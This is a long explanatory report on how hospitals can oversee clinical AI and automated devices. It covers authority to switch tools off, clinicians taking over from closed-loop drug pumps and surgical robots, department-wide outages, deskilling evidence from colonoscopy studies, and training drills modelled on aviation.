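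ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% didn't know whether they had seen a wrong output. The survey is too small to show how common errors are, but the share who didn't know suggests that many errors go unreported.

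ECRI's reports, like the FDA's, can't provide an error rate. By November, ECRI had begun receiving reports about AI and had an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. It was still looking for hospitals to take part.

### Who may switch a tool off

Reporting takes time, and a faulty tool may affect the next patient within minutes. Schabacker advises hospitals to decide who has authority over a tool before they start using it. Health Data Management lists three separate powers: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to restart.

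A hospital could let any clinician disregard the tool for an individual patient and let the nurse in charge suspend it on the ward at any hour. The hospital could require whoever restarts the tool to have seen evidence that the fault is gone. Amoei and colleagues recommend naming the people who can pause a tool and requiring them to order a new audit after any safety signal or major version change. These rules are sensible, but they have not been tested.

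When a hospital suspends a tool, staff may still find the absence of an alert reassuring. Whoever switches it off therefore has to tell every nurse and doctor who relies on it, including those on later shifts.

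## How does a clinician take over an automated task?

When a tool fails or someone switches it off, a person has to take over its task and do it by hand. This takeover can be easy, as when an AI scribe crashes and the doctor types the note instead. Takeover is much harder when the tool was controlling treatment, because the patient's condition keeps changing while the clinician works out what has happened. It is also hard when the tool was doing the work of several people who have since left.

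### Why takeover is hard

The best-known account of the problem comes from industry. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced an automatic control system is, the more crucial its human operator may be. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and the operator is left with the rest, which is mostly watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

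An operator who runs a plant by hand knows what it is doing and what it will probably do next. Bainbridge noted that operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their turn at the controls to build this knowledge. Someone who has only been supervising has to build it after the alarm sounds. A nurse whose patient has spent six hours on a pump that automatically adjusts a blood-pressure drug may know the current pressure, but not that the dose has doubled since midnight.

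Clinicians also usually have to take over when the task is hardest, because the automatic system copes with ordinary conditions and leaves them the unusual ones. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs more skill than average and less other work. But a nurse on a ward is more likely to have extra work, because a patient too unstable for the pump probably needs other treatment too.

Finally, the clinician taking over has had little practice. Skilled operators make a few small adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. People who are out of practice overshoot and then overcorrect. They also can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections. For example, if a drug takes several minutes to raise blood pressure, a nurse who sees no change after one minute may increase the dose again, and the patient's blood pressure then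 climbs too high.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) states that unskilled supervisors wouldn't know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, and a hospital ward differs from a control room. Nurses wash, turn and talk to their patients, so they keep some knowledge of the patient's condition even when a machine sets the dose. They also adjust other drugs by hand. But nurses are more likely than control-room operators to be called away to help someone else.

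How much these problems matter depends on how quickly a failure causes harm. Bainbridge argued that if harm occurs within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. If there are a few minutes, a person can use a well-practised response to gain time. Someone can stop to work out what is wrong only if the process can safely run for longer. A failed insulin pump often leaves that much time, but a failed pump delivering blood-pressure drugs may not.

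### When, to whom, with what and how

A well-designed device can make takeover easier by warning clinicians early and giving them the history they lack. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* works through the design of a hypothetical autonomous infusion pump for intensive care and divides the handover into four decisions. In its example, a patient's blood sugar is not responding well enough to insulin. The last column below adds one way each decision could go wrong.

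| Decision | In the York example | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When to hand over | When the software forecasts that it will lose control of the blood sugar | The warning comes too late, or so early that it is usually false |
| Whom to hand over to | The nurse | The nurse is busy with another patient |
| What to hand over | The reason for the alert, the history of insulin doses and the forecast | The nurse hears an alarm but can't see the history |
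| How to hand over | An audible alarm and an alert in the electronic record | The record system is down |

A forecast can give clinicians much more time to act than an alarm. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 12 mmol/l and rising by 2 an hour, and the doctors want to keep it below 15. An alarm set at 15 would sound only when the patient reached that limit, but a forecast made now gives the nurse 90 minutes, enough to check the drip, repeat the blood test and call a doctor.

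The pump can hand over in this way only if its software can detect that it is reaching its limits. In another York example, a patient with sepsis needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual, and the pump doesn't adjust for this. It has worked well for previous patients with sepsis, so the clinician has good reason to trust it. In this case, the clinician has to start the takeover by comparing the pump's explanation of its doses with what the patient needs.

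York also wants the pump to accommodate how staff work. When a doctor gives an urgent order aloud, the nurse can override the requirement for an electronic prescription, and the pump then reminds the doctor to complete one. Without that option, the pump could delay treatment when a person was trying to take over.

### The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices

In the US, the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers many of the same topics. The guidance applies to closed-loop devices that control drugs, oxygen, anaesthetic gas or body temperature. It is not binding, and it leaves most questions about machine learning to discussions between the manufacturer and the agency.

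A fallback mode is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally. In the FDA's example, a drug pump's sensor becomes disconnected, and the pump keeps delivering the drug at a preset level while it alerts the user. This is often safer than stopping, because a patient who depends on a drug to maintain blood pressure could collapse without it. But the pump can't adjust the dose if the patient gets better or worse, so someone has to take over soon. The FDA asks manufacturers to design these modes around how quickly users can react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need.

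The guidance also covers the start and end of automatic control. Entrance criteria are the information the device needs about the patient and equipment before it begins. Exit criteria are the information it gives the user as automatic control ends. For a drug pump, the user should see why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received, the recent vital signs and how to fix the problem. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. Otherwise, doses the nurse gave by hand would not count toward a limit on the total dose.

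A nurse using a pump with several modes may think it is adjusting the dose when it is running at a fixed rate. The FDA therefore wants devices with several modes to clearly show the current mode and every change of mode on the screen.

Loss of situational awareness means that users know less about the patient or the device because the device now makes the decisions. Alarms don't fully solve this. If a patient is bleeding internally, the falling blood pressure would normally set off the monitor's alarm. But an automated pump raises the dose and keeps the pressure normal, so the alarm stays silent while the patient gets worse. The FDA recommends that devices show current and past doses, with alarms where necessary, and warn the user when they have been delivering their maximum for longer than expected.

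If a tool's instructions rely on the user to notice danger and step in, FDA guidance asks the manufacturer for test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. The manufacturer may need to run the tests in real care, since people's mistakes with automation are hard to predict in a laboratory.

### How automatic blood-pressure control fails

Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, mainly by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors and nurses usually adjust them by hand, and often struggle to keep blood pressure within the target range. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to low pressure. Patients on norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, are outside their target range about half the time.

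With the type of closed-loop system that researchers have used in major surgery and intensive care, patients had low blood pressure less than 2% of the time, compared with 12–26% under manual control. A nurse who switches a working system to manual at every doubt could therefore leave patients worse off.

Felippe and colleagues sort the failures into three groups, one of which is sensor failure. Sensors can lose their signal or give a false one, especially finger cuffs on patients who are shivering or have poor circulation. Takeover was routine in a study of one early system, where monitoring failures, mostly caused by shivering, interrupted automatic control in 7 of 60 patients.

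The control software can also overreact. Researchers upgraded one system to respond to how fast the pressure was changing, which should have helped it correct falls sooner. But the typical gap between actual and target pressure rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, probably because the software treated noise in the signal as real changes. The review recommends that systems switch to simpler, more cautious control when the signal is poor.

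The third group is failures in the connections between the monitor, the software and the pump. If a command doesn't arrive, the pump may keep running at the old rate while the controller's screen shows the new one. A nurse who takes over should therefore read the rate on the pump itself.

The review calls for hospitals to decide in advance who watches the system, what triggers a takeover and how staff record it. Studies carefully report how well the machine controls blood pressure, but rarely how long a patient waits for a person to take control when it can't. They often describe this delay without measuring it, so there is little evidence on how well takeovers go.

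### A sensor at the wrong height

A patient in intensive care is on a pump set to a target mean blood pressure of 70 mmHg. A thin tube in an artery connects through a column of fluid to a pressure sensor on a pole beside the bed. The sensor has to be level with the heart. If it is too high, the weight of the fluid makes the reading too low, by 7.5 mmHg for every 10 cm (Zamith, Walker and colleagues, 2025, *Should I Target the Blood Pressure from the Arterial Line*).

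If someone lowers the bed and leaves the blood pressure sensor about 20 cm above the patient's heart, the displayed pressure drops by about 15 mmHg. The automated drug pump then responds as if the patient's pressure had fallen.

| Time | True pressure | Displayed pressure | Drug rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2 p.m. | 70 | 70 | 6 ml an hour |
| 2 p.m. | 70 | 55 | 6 ml an hour, starting to rise |
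| 2.15 p.m. | 85 | 70 | 10 ml an hour |

By 2.15 p.m. the display is back on target and nothing looks wrong. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for it until it is too large to correct. The patient is now getting far too much of the drug, which can reduce blood flow to the fingers and gut. The higher pressure could also restart bleeding after an operation.

No alarm warns staff that the sensor is at the wrong height, according to *A Low-power wearable acoustic device for accurate invasive arterial pressure monitoring* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The pump won't enter its fallback mode either, because the signal looks normal. A low-pressure alarm may sound at 2 p.m., but it suggests a problem with the patient, and it stops once the pump has raised the displayed pressure. The remaining clues are a sudden drop in displayed pressure when the bed moved,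 a dose that rises for no medical reason, and a patient who looks well.

The nurse can take an independent reading with an ordinary arm cuff. Zamith and colleagues suggest investigating when the two mean pressures differ by more than 10 mmHg. At 2 p.m. the cuff should show about 70 mmHg and the display 55, a difference of about 15, which is enough to investigate.

But the cuff reading can be wrong. In one study of patients with low blood pressure, cuffs read 13 mmHg too high on average and missed 64% of mean pressures below 60. A nurse could therefore see the same two numbers in a patient who really is in danger. Averaging them gives about 63, which would be wrong in either case. It is better to check the sensor's height and look at the patient. Cold or mottled skin, confusion and little urine would suggest the low reading is real, and Zamith and colleagues advise treating it as real until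 there is good reason not to.

**Leaving automatic mode.** The nurse sees that the sensor is too high and the patient is warm and alert. The next step is to switch the pump to manual and call a colleague before moving the sensor, even though moving it takes only seconds. If the nurse moves the sensor while the pump is still in automatic mode, the displayed pressure will suddenly jump by 15, and the software may cut the dose too sharply.

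**A safe manual rate.** At 2.15 p.m. the pump is running at 10 ml an hour because of the error. Stopping the drug would be dangerous because the patient still needs some of it. The best rate to aim for at first is 6 ml an hour, the last rate from when the reading was reliable, provided that nothing else has changed. The nurse can lower the rate towards this in steps, within the limits of the doctor's order or the unit's protocol. Felippe and colleagues report that a change in a norepinephrine infusion takes 3 to 5 minutes to have its effect, so the nurse should wait that long and repeat the cuff reading before making another change.

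**Correcting the sensor.** With the pump in manual mode, the nurse moves the sensor to heart level, opens it to the air to check that it reads zero, and looks for air bubbles or kinks in the tube. The display should now be close to the cuff reading, and if it isn't, there is a second problem.

Automatic control can resume once staff have found and fixed the cause, the two readings agree, and the pressure has stayed steady at the manual rate for perhaps 15 minutes. If the pump requires it, the nurse enters what drug it delivered under manual control, then stays to watch its first few automatic adjustments. The next nurse needs to know what happened, since the patient's bed may move again.

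A 20 cm error is large, but smaller ones are common. Kim and colleagues cite research in which sensors were 11 cm from the correct height on average, and a survey in which only 3.4% of clinicians could identify the correct point on the body. In *Errors in pressure measurements due to changes in pressure transducer levels*, a study of 22 patients having heart surgery, the error was at least 5 mmHg in 18.7% of readings. An 11 cm error shifts the reading by about 8 mmHg. An automatic pump would adjust the dose to the shifted reading, and probably nobody would notice, because the shift is below the 10 mmHg that would prompt an investigation.

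The display can also read too high. If the sensor falls to the floor, 70 cm below the heart, the error is about 50 mmHg, and the pump would then reduce the drug for a patient who needs it.

### Conversion during surgery

With most surgical robots, a surgeon moves the instruments from a console. Taking over means finishing the operation without the robot, either through a large cut or with hand-held keyhole instruments. This is called conversion, and it takes several people. The surgeon at the console isn't wearing sterile clothing and has to scrub in. Meanwhile, an assistant beside the patient controls any bleeding, and others remove the instruments and move the robot's arms out of the way.

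Surgeons can convert because the robot has failed, but also because of bleeding, scar tissue or a tumour they can't reach. A hospital's overall conversion rate is therefore a poor guide to how often its robots break down.

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) studied equipment problems by reviewing 10,624 reports made to the FDA from 2000 to 2013. In 7.3% of the reports (about 775), the team switched to a technique without the robot. The share of all operations would be far lower, since this figure covers only reported problems. Today's robots are also newer than the ones in these reports.

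Taking over from a navigation system looks simpler because the surgeon is already holding the instrument. A surgeon who doubts the display can touch a known point on the bone with the instrument and check whether the screen shows the tip there. If the screen is wrong, the surgeon can realign the scan with the patient's head, continue with the endoscope alone, or stop.

Continuing by hand after a tool fails isn't always safe. Suppose earlier surgery has removed the usual landmarks from a patient's sinuses, and the surgeon agreed to operate only because navigation was available. If the navigation fails, the surgeon has no manual method to fall back on. The safest takeover may be to control the bleeding, close and operate another day.

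### When a whole department loses a tool

A nurse can take over one pump without asking anyone, but when a whole department shares a tool, staff have to agree that it is down. Otherwise, some will work around the failure while others wait for results that aren't coming. The hospital should name a person on every shift who can declare an outage. A simple trigger for declaring one helps, such as no new results for 15 minutes during a busy period. Declaring an outage that turns out to be brief wastes some effort, but waiting two hours for certainty could delay the diagnosis of a stroke.

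In the radiology talk that AuntMinnie reported, Ellen Sun recommended announcing an outage with structured messages that tell staff what to do. One might read: "Scan sorting is down from 02.10. Read emergency head scans first. Next update at 03.00." Sun suggested using Microsoft Teams or WhatsApp, which work only if staff can still get online. During the New Mexico cyberattack, staff had to take mobile devices off the hospital's Wi-Fi. A paper list of phone numbers is a useful backup.

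Next, somebody has to decide what can wait. If an AI tool was sorting scans by urgency, a radiologist can sort them by reading the doctors' requests instead. Reading 30 requests at 10 seconds each takes five minutes. A head scan for sudden weakness, which might otherwise wait nearly two hours behind routine cases, would then move near the top. But a scan with a bleed that nobody suspected won't be moved up, and finding those bleeds was a large part of the tool's value.

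The substitute depends on the tool.

| Lost tool | Substitute | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A paper chart that gives points for abnormal pulse, breathing and blood pressure | Nurses' time |
| AI scribe | A note that the doctor types or writes | Shorter notes or longer appointments |
| Closed-loop insulin pump | Injections or a fixed pump rate, with frequent blood tests | Poorer control of blood sugar |
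| Software that reads scans | Extra human readers | Delay, if nobody is available |

Even a small task adds up across a hospital. If the paper chart takes one extra minute per patient four times a day, 500 patients need 2,000 extra minutes a day, or about 33 hours of nursing time.

Staff also need a record of what they did. Sun recommended a central log of each scan, who read it, any critical findings and when someone reported them to the doctor who ordered the scan. A spreadsheet on a laptop or a sheet of paper would do.

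After the system returns, someone has to compare the log with the restored records to find scans without a report and results that never reached a doctor. Staff also have to enter the readings they recorded on paper before they can trust a risk score again. If the hospital runs the missed cases through the tool, it is better to send the results to one reviewer than straight to the wards. Hundreds of old alerts at once could hide a new one, and some would be for patients who had gone home. The reviewer can start with cases where a late finding would still change treatment.

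### Ten extra hours a day

A manual substitute for an AI tool is little use without people to carry it out. Suppose two radiologists used to read every scan in a screening programme, and AI has replaced one of them for 600 scans a day. If a radiologist takes one minute per scan, an outage adds 10 hours of reading a day. If a person can do about five hours of careful screening a day, the programme needs two extra readers.

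If the department can't find the extra reader-hours during an AI outage, the work piles up. After three days, 1,800 scans need a second reading, which takes 30 hours at one minute a scan. With two spare reader-hours a day, clearing the backlog would take 15 working days. One minute may also be too optimistic for readers who have got used to sharing the work with AI. At 90 seconds a scan, the daily requirement during the outage rises from 10 hours to 15.

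For a screening programme, the best plan may be to wait until the AI is working again. Most people being screened are healthy, and a delay of a few days will rarely matter. The AI can then read the 1,800 scans quickly, leaving staff to handle only the cases it flags. Relying on one radiologist's reading would avoid the delay but miss some cancers that a second reading would have found.

Emergency scans can't wait until the AI is working again, so an emergency department needs readers it can call in at short notice. The rest of the time, they could do research, teaching or routine work that can wait, as long as they still know how to read emergency scans. A hospital that cut two posts when it introduced the AI may have to hire temporary staff, who may be hard to find if the same failure has affected nearby hospitals.

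### Who is left when the technicians go?

This question will soon arise at Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center in Ohio, which is replacing dozens of telemetry technicians with new technology, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*. Telemetry technicians watch the heart rhythms of patients across several wards and alert the nurse when something changes. Bon Secours Mercy Health's job advert, *Telemetry Tech*, lists monitoring, reporting and recording heart rhythms under the direction of a registered nurse.

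The hospital says it wants to "bring critical information closer to the bedside" and support more direct, responsive care. This could well help, because a technician now has to notice the change, find the right nurse and explain it, while an automatic alert can reach the nurse in seconds. Technicians also make mistakes. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens.

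Wilkins warns of more false alarms for nurses, less vigilance, and greater exposure to cyberattacks and internet outages. The workers' union was meeting the hospital's managers to discuss what would happen to those affected. Wilkins describes the new technology as AI, but in its quoted statements the hospital calls it patient monitoring technology and doesn't explain how it works or who would watch the heart rhythms if it failed.

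Nurses would probably take over watching the telemetry, but they can't do this for long. Suppose a hospital has 120 patients on telemetry and one technician can watch 40. It needs three people watching at all times, or 72 hours of work a day. Nurses who care for five patients each can look at a screen between other tasks, but they can't watch it continuously. A dangerous rhythm can kill within minutes, so monitoring can't wait until tomorrow the way reading scans can.

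The hospital could prepare by training some nurses or other staff to watch the screens, or by arranging for another hospital to watch them remotely, though remote monitoring would fail if the network went down. It could also keep enough portable monitors for the patients at highest risk, since these sound their own alarms at the bedside. Some of the departing technicians might agree to stay on call. These arrangements would all be easier to make while the technicians still work there and can teach their emergency replacements.

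## What training keeps staff able to spot failures and work without the tool?

A doctor or nurse can take over from a tool only if they can still do the task without it. The best evidence on whether people keep that ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. AI tools for colonoscopy mark anything on the video that looks like a growth, usually with a box.

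### The Polish colonoscopy study

Four Polish centres started using one of these tools in late 2021, and from then on the examination date decided whether the endoscopist had AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the change, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou's (2025) review of their study. The 19 endoscopists averaged 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

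This looks like deskilling, the loss of an ability through relying on a tool, but anything else that changed between the two periods compared could be the cause. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier endoscopists may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

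The share of patients who were women also dropped, from 62% to 55%. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this change should have raised detection slightly. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences.

The procedures with AI give a stronger reason for doubt. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of them, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. They used ENDO-AID, which raised detection by about 26% in the trials that *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026) pooled. The same increase from the starting rate of 28.4% would give about 36%. Detection was therefore lower than expected both with and without AI. A heavier workload would explain both results, but so would endoscopists starting to search less carefully in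 every procedure.

Zhou mentions a possible mechanism from an earlier study, in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the AI was on. Someone used to waiting for the AI to draw a box may keep waiting when it is off. Yuichi Mori, the senior researcher on the Polish study, says in The ASCO Post that if AI makes endoscopists worse without it, earlier trials may have exaggerated its benefit. His reason is that the doctors in the comparison group had been using AI at other times.

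The study doesn't show that more cancers went undetected. Endoscopists found 6 cancers before the change and 8 after it, and the number of advanced adenomas per procedure was nearly the same.

### Two studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the same endoscopists worked with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The study included 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of procedures before AI arrived kept getting better at finding them unaided. The others neither improved nor declined.

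Three years is long enough for doctors to improve through practice alone, so AI might have slowed their progress without causing a visible fall. Detection rate is also a disputed measure. Henry and East (2026) noted in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the group examined without AI had more large adenomas and more cancers. They suggest that AI draws attention to tiny, mostly harmless growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If they are right, an endoscopist's detection rate could stay steady while the search got worse.

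In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team answers that there were few cancers, 31 in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. The cancers also averaged about 2 cm across, and AI mostly helps with small, subtle growths. The team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed. That is plausible, since few endoscopists would overlook a 2 cm tumour because of a box elsewhere on the screen, but the data can't prove it. The team also accepts that the study can't separate the effect of AI from skills that people learned by using it, because everyone kept switching between the two kinds of room.

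A Norwegian trial avoided the switching. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 procedures. The researchers counted the procedures in which the endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
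|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier procedures) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's rise with AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, that group did no better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced group, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so the trial can't exclude a moderate loss of skill.

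The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Norwegians measured unaided skill after the AI had been permanently withdrawn, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once people stop using the tool. That would help little during an outage, when staff, like the Polish endoscopists, are used to the tool and suddenly without it.

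Outside colonoscopy, researchers have barely measured deskilling from AI. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, describe it as plausible but not established in heart surgery. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* found no direct evidence of it among people who perform ultrasound scans. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) is a survey of opinions about the risk in lung procedures, so it can't show whether anyone's skill has declined.

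### Losing a skill and never learning it

An endoscopist with 28 years' experience who gets lazy about searching has a skill to recover, but a trainee who has always had a box on the screen may never have learned to search. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, call the trainee's problem "never skilling" and consider it the more fundamental concern for young doctors. They would also count "mis-skilling", learning to do the task wrongly.

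Trainees are also the people AI helps most visibly. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) pools randomised trials and reaches the conclusion in its title. Velicki and colleagues argue that the real test is whether performance lasts when the guidance stops. The inexperienced Norwegians lost most of their improvement when they stopped using AI, though they did not get worse than they had been at the start. They had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it can't show what happens to someone who starts with AI on the first day. *Reply to Henry and East* cites a retrospective study in which AI use during early training was followed by better colonoscopies later, so early use isn't necessarily harmful.

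*When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists. Early-career endoscopists tended to respond to every alert, even for tiny growths that probably didn't matter. Those in mid-career searched for themselves and used the AI as a backup. Most late-career endoscopists found the alerts distracting and stopped using the tool. Barkun and colleagues suggest that beginners practise both with and without AI, while late-career colleagues may need help coping with the alerts. With so few interviews, this is a hypothesis, but it is a good reason not to give everybody the same course.

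Ong and colleagues propose restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they have basic competence. A hospital could apply this one task at a time. For example, a junior doctor might read 200 chest X-rays with a supervisor before seeing the software's output for any of them, though nobody knows whether 200 is the right number.

### What airlines do, and the Asiana crash

Airlines have worked on the same problem for decades. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic throttle to control their speed as they came in to land at San Francisco. They had set it up incorrectly without realising, and because they trusted it, they did not monitor the speed themselves. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air, and the crash destroyed it, killed passengers and injured many more.

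Ong and colleagues, a group of eye specialists and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, use the crash to show that automation can still catch crews unprepared, even in a mature safety system. The pilots had to notice that something was wrong and then fly the aircraft by hand in the little time left. Long use of automation can weaken both abilities.

Airlines train pilots both to spot automation failures and to fly without automation. They encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good or there is little else to do, so that their first manual landing in months doesn't happen in an emergency. Pilots must also train in realistic simulators, where instructors can give them failures they may never meet in the air. The EU requires 48 hours of this training every three years. During flights, pilots regularly record their altitude, fuel and remaining time and compare them with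 the plan, which keeps them involved while the autopilot flies. If they stop understanding what the automation is doing, they are supposed to reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they understand the situation again.

The reforms behind these habits began in the late 1970s and became normal practice only by the late 1990s.

### From the cockpit to the hospital

Ong and colleagues propose that medicine adopt versions of these practices, including a minimum amount of work without AI, simulated AI failures, and regular tests of how well clinicians perform unaided. They note that hospitals often test AI tools but rarely test doctors who have finished their specialist exams. One exception is the UK's screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests the people who grade its photographs.

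They also want clinicians to know how a tool works in practical terms, including which factors raised a patient's risk score. A nurse doesn't need to understand neural networks to see that a score depends heavily on a blood test taken yesterday.

The comparison with aviation has limits, most of which Ong and colleagues acknowledge. Patients with the same disease may vary more than aircraft of the same model, which behave almost identically. Patients can also refuse a treatment or go home. Aviation has well-funded central bodies that can make every airline follow a rule, while health care's safety organisations are more fragmented.

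The tools also differ. An automatic landing system has a stated maximum crosswind, above which pilots may not use it. Nobody can give doctors a similar limit for a language model, which may summarise one patient's record correctly and invent an allergy in the next, so training can teach them what kinds of error to expect but not exactly when those errors will occur.

### A training programme

A hospital could combine these proposals in a programme like the one below. The amounts are rough suggestions, because no study has established how much training is enough.

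| Part | What staff do | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the tool | Learn its intended use, its weak points and what its errors look like | One hour before first use, and again after a major update |
| Wrong outputs | Judge real outputs from the past, some of them wrong | 30 minutes, twice a year |
| Simulated failures | Deal with lost navigation, corrupted data or wrong advice in a training room | One hour a year |
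| Unannounced breaks | Work for a session after someone switches the tool off | Once or twice a year |
| Unaided cases | Do a minimum number of cases without AI | Depends on the task |
| Measurement | Take a test without AI on cases with known answers | 30 minutes a year |

Misra, Keane and Hogg (2024), in *How should we train clinicians for artificial intelligence in healthcare?*, point out that makers of AI medical devices already have to provide training on their products. They want this training to cover not only how to operate the tool but also which patients it doesn't suit and how its errors show up in everyday work. They also recommend that the hospital help design the course, because the vendor may not know about local risks. For example, staff who use software that looks for bleeding on head scans should learn that earlier brain surgery can cause errors, and they should know if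 the hospital is about to replace its scanner.

A department can use its own incident reports to build an exercise in spotting wrong outputs. Suppose staff see 20 past outputs, of which 5 were wrong. The instructor should count both the wrong outputs they accepted and the correct ones they rejected. Otherwise, a nurse who rejected all 20 would get full marks despite rejecting 15 correct outputs.

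**Simulated failures.** Velicki and colleagues say surgeons should practise for loss of navigation, corrupted data, incorrect prompts, device failure, an emergency switch to open surgery, and disagreement between the software and what the surgeon finds. The FDA also advises makers of closed-loop devices to include automation failures in their training. Eye surgeons have a similar exercise, called a fire drill, for a rare complication of cataract surgery, but Ong and colleagues say it usually happens ad hoc.

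**Unannounced breaks.** If staff know the AI will be off on Thursday, they can prepare, so the hospital learns little about how they would cope with a real outage. Ong and colleagues therefore suggest surprise breaks. The safest way to run one is to hide the tool's output from the staff taking part while a colleague elsewhere still sees it and can step in. The manager should choose a day with enough staff and cancel the break if there is an emergency.

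**Unaided cases.** Nobody has worked out how many cases staff must handle without the tool to keep a skill, and the number is bound to differ between tasks. Someone who reads scans all day may keep that skill by reading a few a week without the tool. A nurse who has managed a drug pump by hand twice in a year probably needs simulator practice as well.

Everyday results are a poor way to test an individual's skill. To detect a fall like the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, with 80% power, a hospital would need about 820 of that person's procedures before the change and 820 after it. Most of the Norwegian endoscopists did around 100 in each phase. Six of the 13 got worse between the first and last phases and five got better, but chance alone could produce that pattern. A set of stored scans or videos with known answers works better because everyone sees the same cases and the hospital can include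 plenty of abnormal ones.

### Planting errors in real work

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing staff during ordinary work by deliberately adding a mistake to an AI tool's output and seeing whether the user notices. These drills resemble the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff.

In their medical example, an AI tool drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails. As a drill, about one draft in 1,000 contains a small but important medical error. If the doctor tries to send it, the system blocks the email and points out the mistake. Doctors can suspend the drills when a reply is urgent. Somebody then has to check that nothing harmful got through, and explain to the doctor that they should neither trust AI advice blindly nor reject it automatically.

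A doctor who sends 200 emails a week would meet about ten of these errors a year. That is too few to judge one doctor, but a department of 30 would produce about 300 results a year. If most of them miss the errors, the problem is more likely to be the tool or a lack of time to check it than their attitude. Hunter and colleagues recommend a simple warning first, then a course for people who keep missing errors, and changes to the system if the problem is widespread. In an extreme case, the organisation would remove the tool.

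Planting errors as a test is safe only where something can stop them before they reach a patient. Software can block an email, but it can't stop a nurse from walking past a patient whose risk score someone has lowered as a test. Hunter and colleagues would run such drills in a separate training environment, even though people may behave less naturally there. They also warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked, become too sceptical of good advice, or switch to unmonitored AI tools on the internet.

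### One drill, from briefing to debriefing

The following one-hour drill is for a team that uses surgical navigation in sinus operations. The surgeon, a nurse and an anaesthetist operate on a plastic model of a head, with a scan that matches it.

| Minutes | What happens | What the instructor records |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Briefing. The surgeon describes the plan and the main landmarks from the scan. | Whether the plan would work without navigation |
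| 10–20 | The navigation works normally. | How often the surgeon checks the display against a landmark |
| 20–30 | The instructor shifts the instrument on the display by 3 mm. No alarm sounds. | How long the team takes to notice, and which clue they notice first |
| 30–35 | The screen goes blank. | Who says so aloud, and whether the surgeon continues with the endoscope or stops |
| 35–60 | Debriefing | One change that the team will make |

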